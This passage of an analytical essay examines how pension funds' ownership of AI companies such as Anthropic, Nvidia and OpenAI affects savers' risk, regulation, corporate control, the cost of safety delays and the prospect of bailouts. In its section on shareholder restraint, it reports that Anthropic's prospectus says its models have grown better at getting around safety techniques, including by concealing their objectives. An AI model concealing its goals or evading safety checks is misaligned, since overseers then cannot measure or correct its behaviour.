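Different assumptions would change the ranking, but savers would still need to be fairly confident of a bust before expecting to gain from a change. Lamont's 70% is not the chance of a crash, so it does not justify that confidence. A saver close to retirement might still accept a lower average result in exchange for a smaller possible loss.

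Holding the whole market costs least in fees and trading and guarantees a share in whichever companies succeed, but it exposes a fund to the full loss in a bust. Equal weighting reduces that loss most in this example, but it requires a fund to keep selling the shares that have risen most. A cap has the same drawback to a lesser degree. A fund that had capped its holding of Nvidia, for example, would have missed part of the company's gains.

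Holding foreign shares has lowered returns in some periods and raised them in others. The US share of the world market rose from 42% at the start of 2010 to 62% at the end of 2025, largely because American shares did better. But in 2025, shares in developed markets outside North America returned 31.2% and the S&P 500 returned 17.9%, according to Roy and colleagues. Holding foreign shares does not remove AI risk, as the fall in share prices in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan in November 2026 showed.

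Bonds protect a saver best when interest rates fall during the crash. The type of bond also matters, because AI exposure appears in bonds, private credit and property as well as shares, as Benham and MacLellan point out in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*. Government bonds avoid the risk that an AI company defaults, but they still lose value if interest rates rise.

For young savers, the larger drawback of bonds is slower growth. If shares return 5% a year after inflation and bonds return 2%, $100,000 held entirely in shares grows to about $552,000 over 35 years, compared with about $408,000 if 30% is kept in bonds throughout. Workplace Journal's *AI-related stocks drive growth for younger generations in DC default investment strategies* (2025) reports that British savers about 30 years from retirement had gained from their larger holdings of shares.

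An older saver who already owns bonds could instead spend those first. In the earlier example, the 64-year-old could withdraw $50,000 from bonds over ten years and sell no shares. After the 40% fall and recovery, $50,000 would remain instead of $40,000. This requires owning shares and bonds separately, since a withdrawal from a target-date fund sells some of both. It also leaves the saver with only shares to live on at 74, even if prices have not recovered.

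Cumbo and McDougall reported in *UK. Pensions dump US equities over AI fears* that some large UK schemes, managing more than £200 billion, said in late 2025 that they had been moving money from US shares to other regions or buying protection against a fall. A scheme that sold an S&P 500 fund at the end of that year had missed a price gain of about 14% by 6 October 2026, when the index reached its record. That gain had shrunk to about 1% by 20 November and recovered to about 7% by 4 December.

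## How pension ownership could change the regulation and conduct of AI companies

When savers own AI companies through their pensions, a rule that lowers those companies' share prices also reduces the value of millions of voters' savings. Governments may therefore hesitate to limit data centres, to delay the release of a model or to pause AI development. This could happen even if savers do not know what they own, provided politicians expect to be blamed for a fall.

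When George W. Bush wanted to privatise Social Security, the US state pension, some of his supporters similarly argued that more shareholders would mean more voters on the right, according to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*.

This pressure comes mainly from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which index funds have owned for years. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have so far added little to it. A saver with $100,000 in a total-market fund had about $150 in Anthropic at first, so a rule that halved Anthropic's value would have cost the saver $75. A rule that cut the value of the ten largest US companies by 20% would cost a saver with the same sum in an S&P 500 fund about $8,000.

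Shares fell on 5 November 2026 because investors feared that newly elected Democrats would slow data centre building. Almazora reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium and that an index of chip makers lost nearly 10% before any law had changed. A politician who proposes a limit on AI can therefore expect to see the effect on pensions within a day.

But the same events count against the argument. Many voters had AI shares in their pensions and still elected politicians who wanted to slow the industry, though they may have chosen them for other reasons. If investors had believed that savers' holdings made limits on the industry politically impossible, the election result should not have frightened them. Anthropic did not seem to count on that protection either. Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* that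 its filing showed a company "rightly worried about its regulatory future".

Donald Trump's recent conduct is mixed evidence on whether savers' ownership deters governments from harming AI companies. He said he had persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, which suggests that a fall in AI shares can move a president to act. But in February he said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk, and the two sides are still in court. Anthropic was a private company in February, but Ontario's teachers already owned part of it through their pension plan. Savers' ownership may be better at deterring rules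 that would lower the whole market than at deterring action against one company.

### Whether owning shares changes voters' views

Two experiments tested whether owning shares changes people's politics. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) studied 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before Israel's 2015 election. They offered 1,036 of them, chosen at random, shares or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100, and offered the other 309 nothing. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies or indexes. For up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holdings each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not connect the questions with the investments.

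In the control group, 25% voted for parties that favoured peace talks, and taking part raised that share by 4 to 6 percentage points. It lowered the share voting for parties sceptical of talks by 4 to 5 points, from 36% in the control group. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

The effect was at least as strong among people whose assets the researchers had cashed in before the election, and $50 had almost as much effect as $100, so participants were not simply voting to protect their investments. Jha and Shayo think following the market made people more aware of what the conflict cost the economy.

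For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment with 2,700 adults in England. They gave 1,560 of them £50 to invest over six weeks. Some traded real shares with real money, while others used play money or bought assets tied to the results of American sports teams.

People who traded shares with real money moved to the right on questions such as inequality and redistribution. The shift was 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, according to VoxEU. They also moved right on market regulation and taxes. Their support for letting people invest national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 24%. Trading with play money had no detectable effect.

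Trading shares did not move people to the right on every question. *Resisting Populism through Financial Market Exposure* (Jha, 2026) found that the same British experiment raised the vote to remain in the European Union by about 3 points, though the statistical evidence is weaker. In all these results, people moved towards policies they had come to associate with prosperity. For AI, that would probably mean supporting lighter regulation, unless they thought an AI accident was a greater threat to the economy than regulation.

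The experiments are a poor guide to how most pension savers would behave. Participants had to make a decision every week, whereas a saver with a target-date fund can ignore it for years and may not know that it owns Nvidia. People who had already sold their shares changed their votes as much as those who still owned some, so attention seems to matter more than ownership. The results apply better to people who bought Anthropic's shares themselves.

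Politicians could hesitate even if savers' opinions never changed. A sudden loss might make people pay attention to a pension they had ignored.

### How shareholders could restrain AI companies

Public ownership could also make AI companies more careful. A listed company must disclose its main risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that it also says Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

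Such warnings inform regulators and the public as well as investors. They also protect Anthropic, because a shareholder can hardly accuse it of hiding a risk it described at length. Disclosure did not satisfy Scherer (2026), who pointed out in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* that nobody had formally audited the company's 2026 results, and argued that workers and retirees would bear the losses.

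A fund that owns the whole market has a further reason to favor caution, because it also owns shares in the companies that an AI accident would harm. If a reckless release raised Anthropic's share price by 20%, a saver with $150 in Anthropic and $99,850 in other companies would gain $30. An expected loss of 0.03% on the other shares would cancel that gain. The fund also gains little from a race between AI companies, since it owns shares in most of the competitors and one company's gain is often another's loss.

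Large index funds have rarely voted as this reasoning suggests. By Vanguard's count, its funds supported none of about 400 shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters at US companies in 2024. Proposals on the social effects of AI usually belong to this category. Vanguard says it votes to protect long-term returns at each company, so it has little reason to consider how one company's conduct might harm others its funds hold.

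A public pension fund has tried a more direct approach. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking the company to delay its IPO and citing growing concerns about safety and security, according to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed five weeks later. The letter shows that pension managers do not always put a quick profit first, but also that they may have little influence.

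### Who controls Anthropic

Even if all pension funds voted for more caution, they could not outvote Anthropic's founders. The table shows the company's five share classes, as described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
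|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

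Lichtenberg reports that each founder can keep a say over the 50.1% vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their single Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, it could in principle insist on a costly delay. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

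Outside shareholders would find it hard to make the trust do its job. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), they must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the case to enforce the trust's terms in court. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, 10% would be 1 billion shares, slightly more than the company sold in its IPO.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This makes decisions that reduce profit easier to defend, but does not require them. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company can sue over how directors balance these interests if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is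 less. People harmed by the company who own no shares cannot sue on this ground.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this status. Weak voting rights do not seem to have hurt investors in other technology companies. Lichtenberg reports Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. Investors may therefore have little financial reason to demand more control.

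### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation then owned about 26% of the business but could appoint and remove all the directors.

OpenAI accepted a stricter duty on safety and security than Anthropic has. It agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors deciding such matters must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The effect depends on who decides whether a matter concerns safety. A plan to release a model early, for example, could count as a safety decision or a commercial one. A stock market listing would not by itself remove the foundation's control, but it would give OpenAI a daily share price and many more owners with an interest in the outcome of such decisions.

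### What a safety delay would cost

Anthropic tells investors that its safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessments and plans are adequate, according to Sharma. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that a model adds relatively little to the risks rivals already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the assessment.

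Sharma suggests that companies should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a delay cost it that much, it could easily afford the loss, since it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, according to Mowshowitz. But if news of the delay also lowered its share price by 1%, shareholders would lose about $16 billion, based on the price on 3 December.

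Outside shareholders could not vote to stop the delay, but the founders each own about 240 million shares and have pledged to give away 80% of them. At the same price, the rest would be worth about $5.8 billion, so a founder who kept that pledge would still lose about $58 million if the price fell 1%. Employees paid partly in shares would also lose money.

Anthropic had become less willing to pause on its own before it listed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the company removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Public shareholders cannot have caused this change, although private investors had just put $30 billion into the company.

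Amodei has since called for an industry-wide slowdown, Digital Journal reports. A rule that bound every AI company would hurt Anthropic less than delaying alone, because customers could not simply switch to a rival with a newer model. Savers who own the whole market might still lose money if the rule reduced AI spending. The interests of pension funds and Anthropic's shareholders could therefore differ, and the funds might have more to lose.

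### Whether governments would rescue AI companies

Pension ownership could also make people expect the government to rescue AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop", or guarantee, for the borrowing that pays for OpenAI's chips. She said within hours that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other American companies would replace any that failed. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

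Nvidia has since offered OpenAI $105 billion in guarantees for its Ohio site, so a private company has taken on some of the risk that Friar had raised with the government. If Nvidia could not cover the loss, the question of whether to use public money might come up again.

Sacks's reasoning works best when one company fails and its rivals are healthy. In a general downturn, several AI companies and their suppliers could be in trouble at once, and a new competitor would not restore lost pension savings. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI shares would also bear some of the risk. The pressure for a rescue could therefore come from workers as well as savers.

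Even the possibility of a government rescue can lower a company's borrowing costs. Suppose a lender thinks an AI company has a 10% chance of defaulting each year and that a default would wipe out half the loan. The lender needs to charge about 5% a year to cover the expected loss. If it thinks the government would cover that loss half the time, it needs only 2.5%, which saves the company $2.5 billion a year on a $100 billion loan. Cheaper borrowing encourages the company to build more, which makes a rescue harder to refuse. A government that wants to avoid this has to persuade lenders that it would let the company fail, which is difficult if they know that many pensions depend on it.

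Taxpayers could also end up paying for the harm an AI company does. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so victims or the government would bear any costs that the company and its insurers could not pay.
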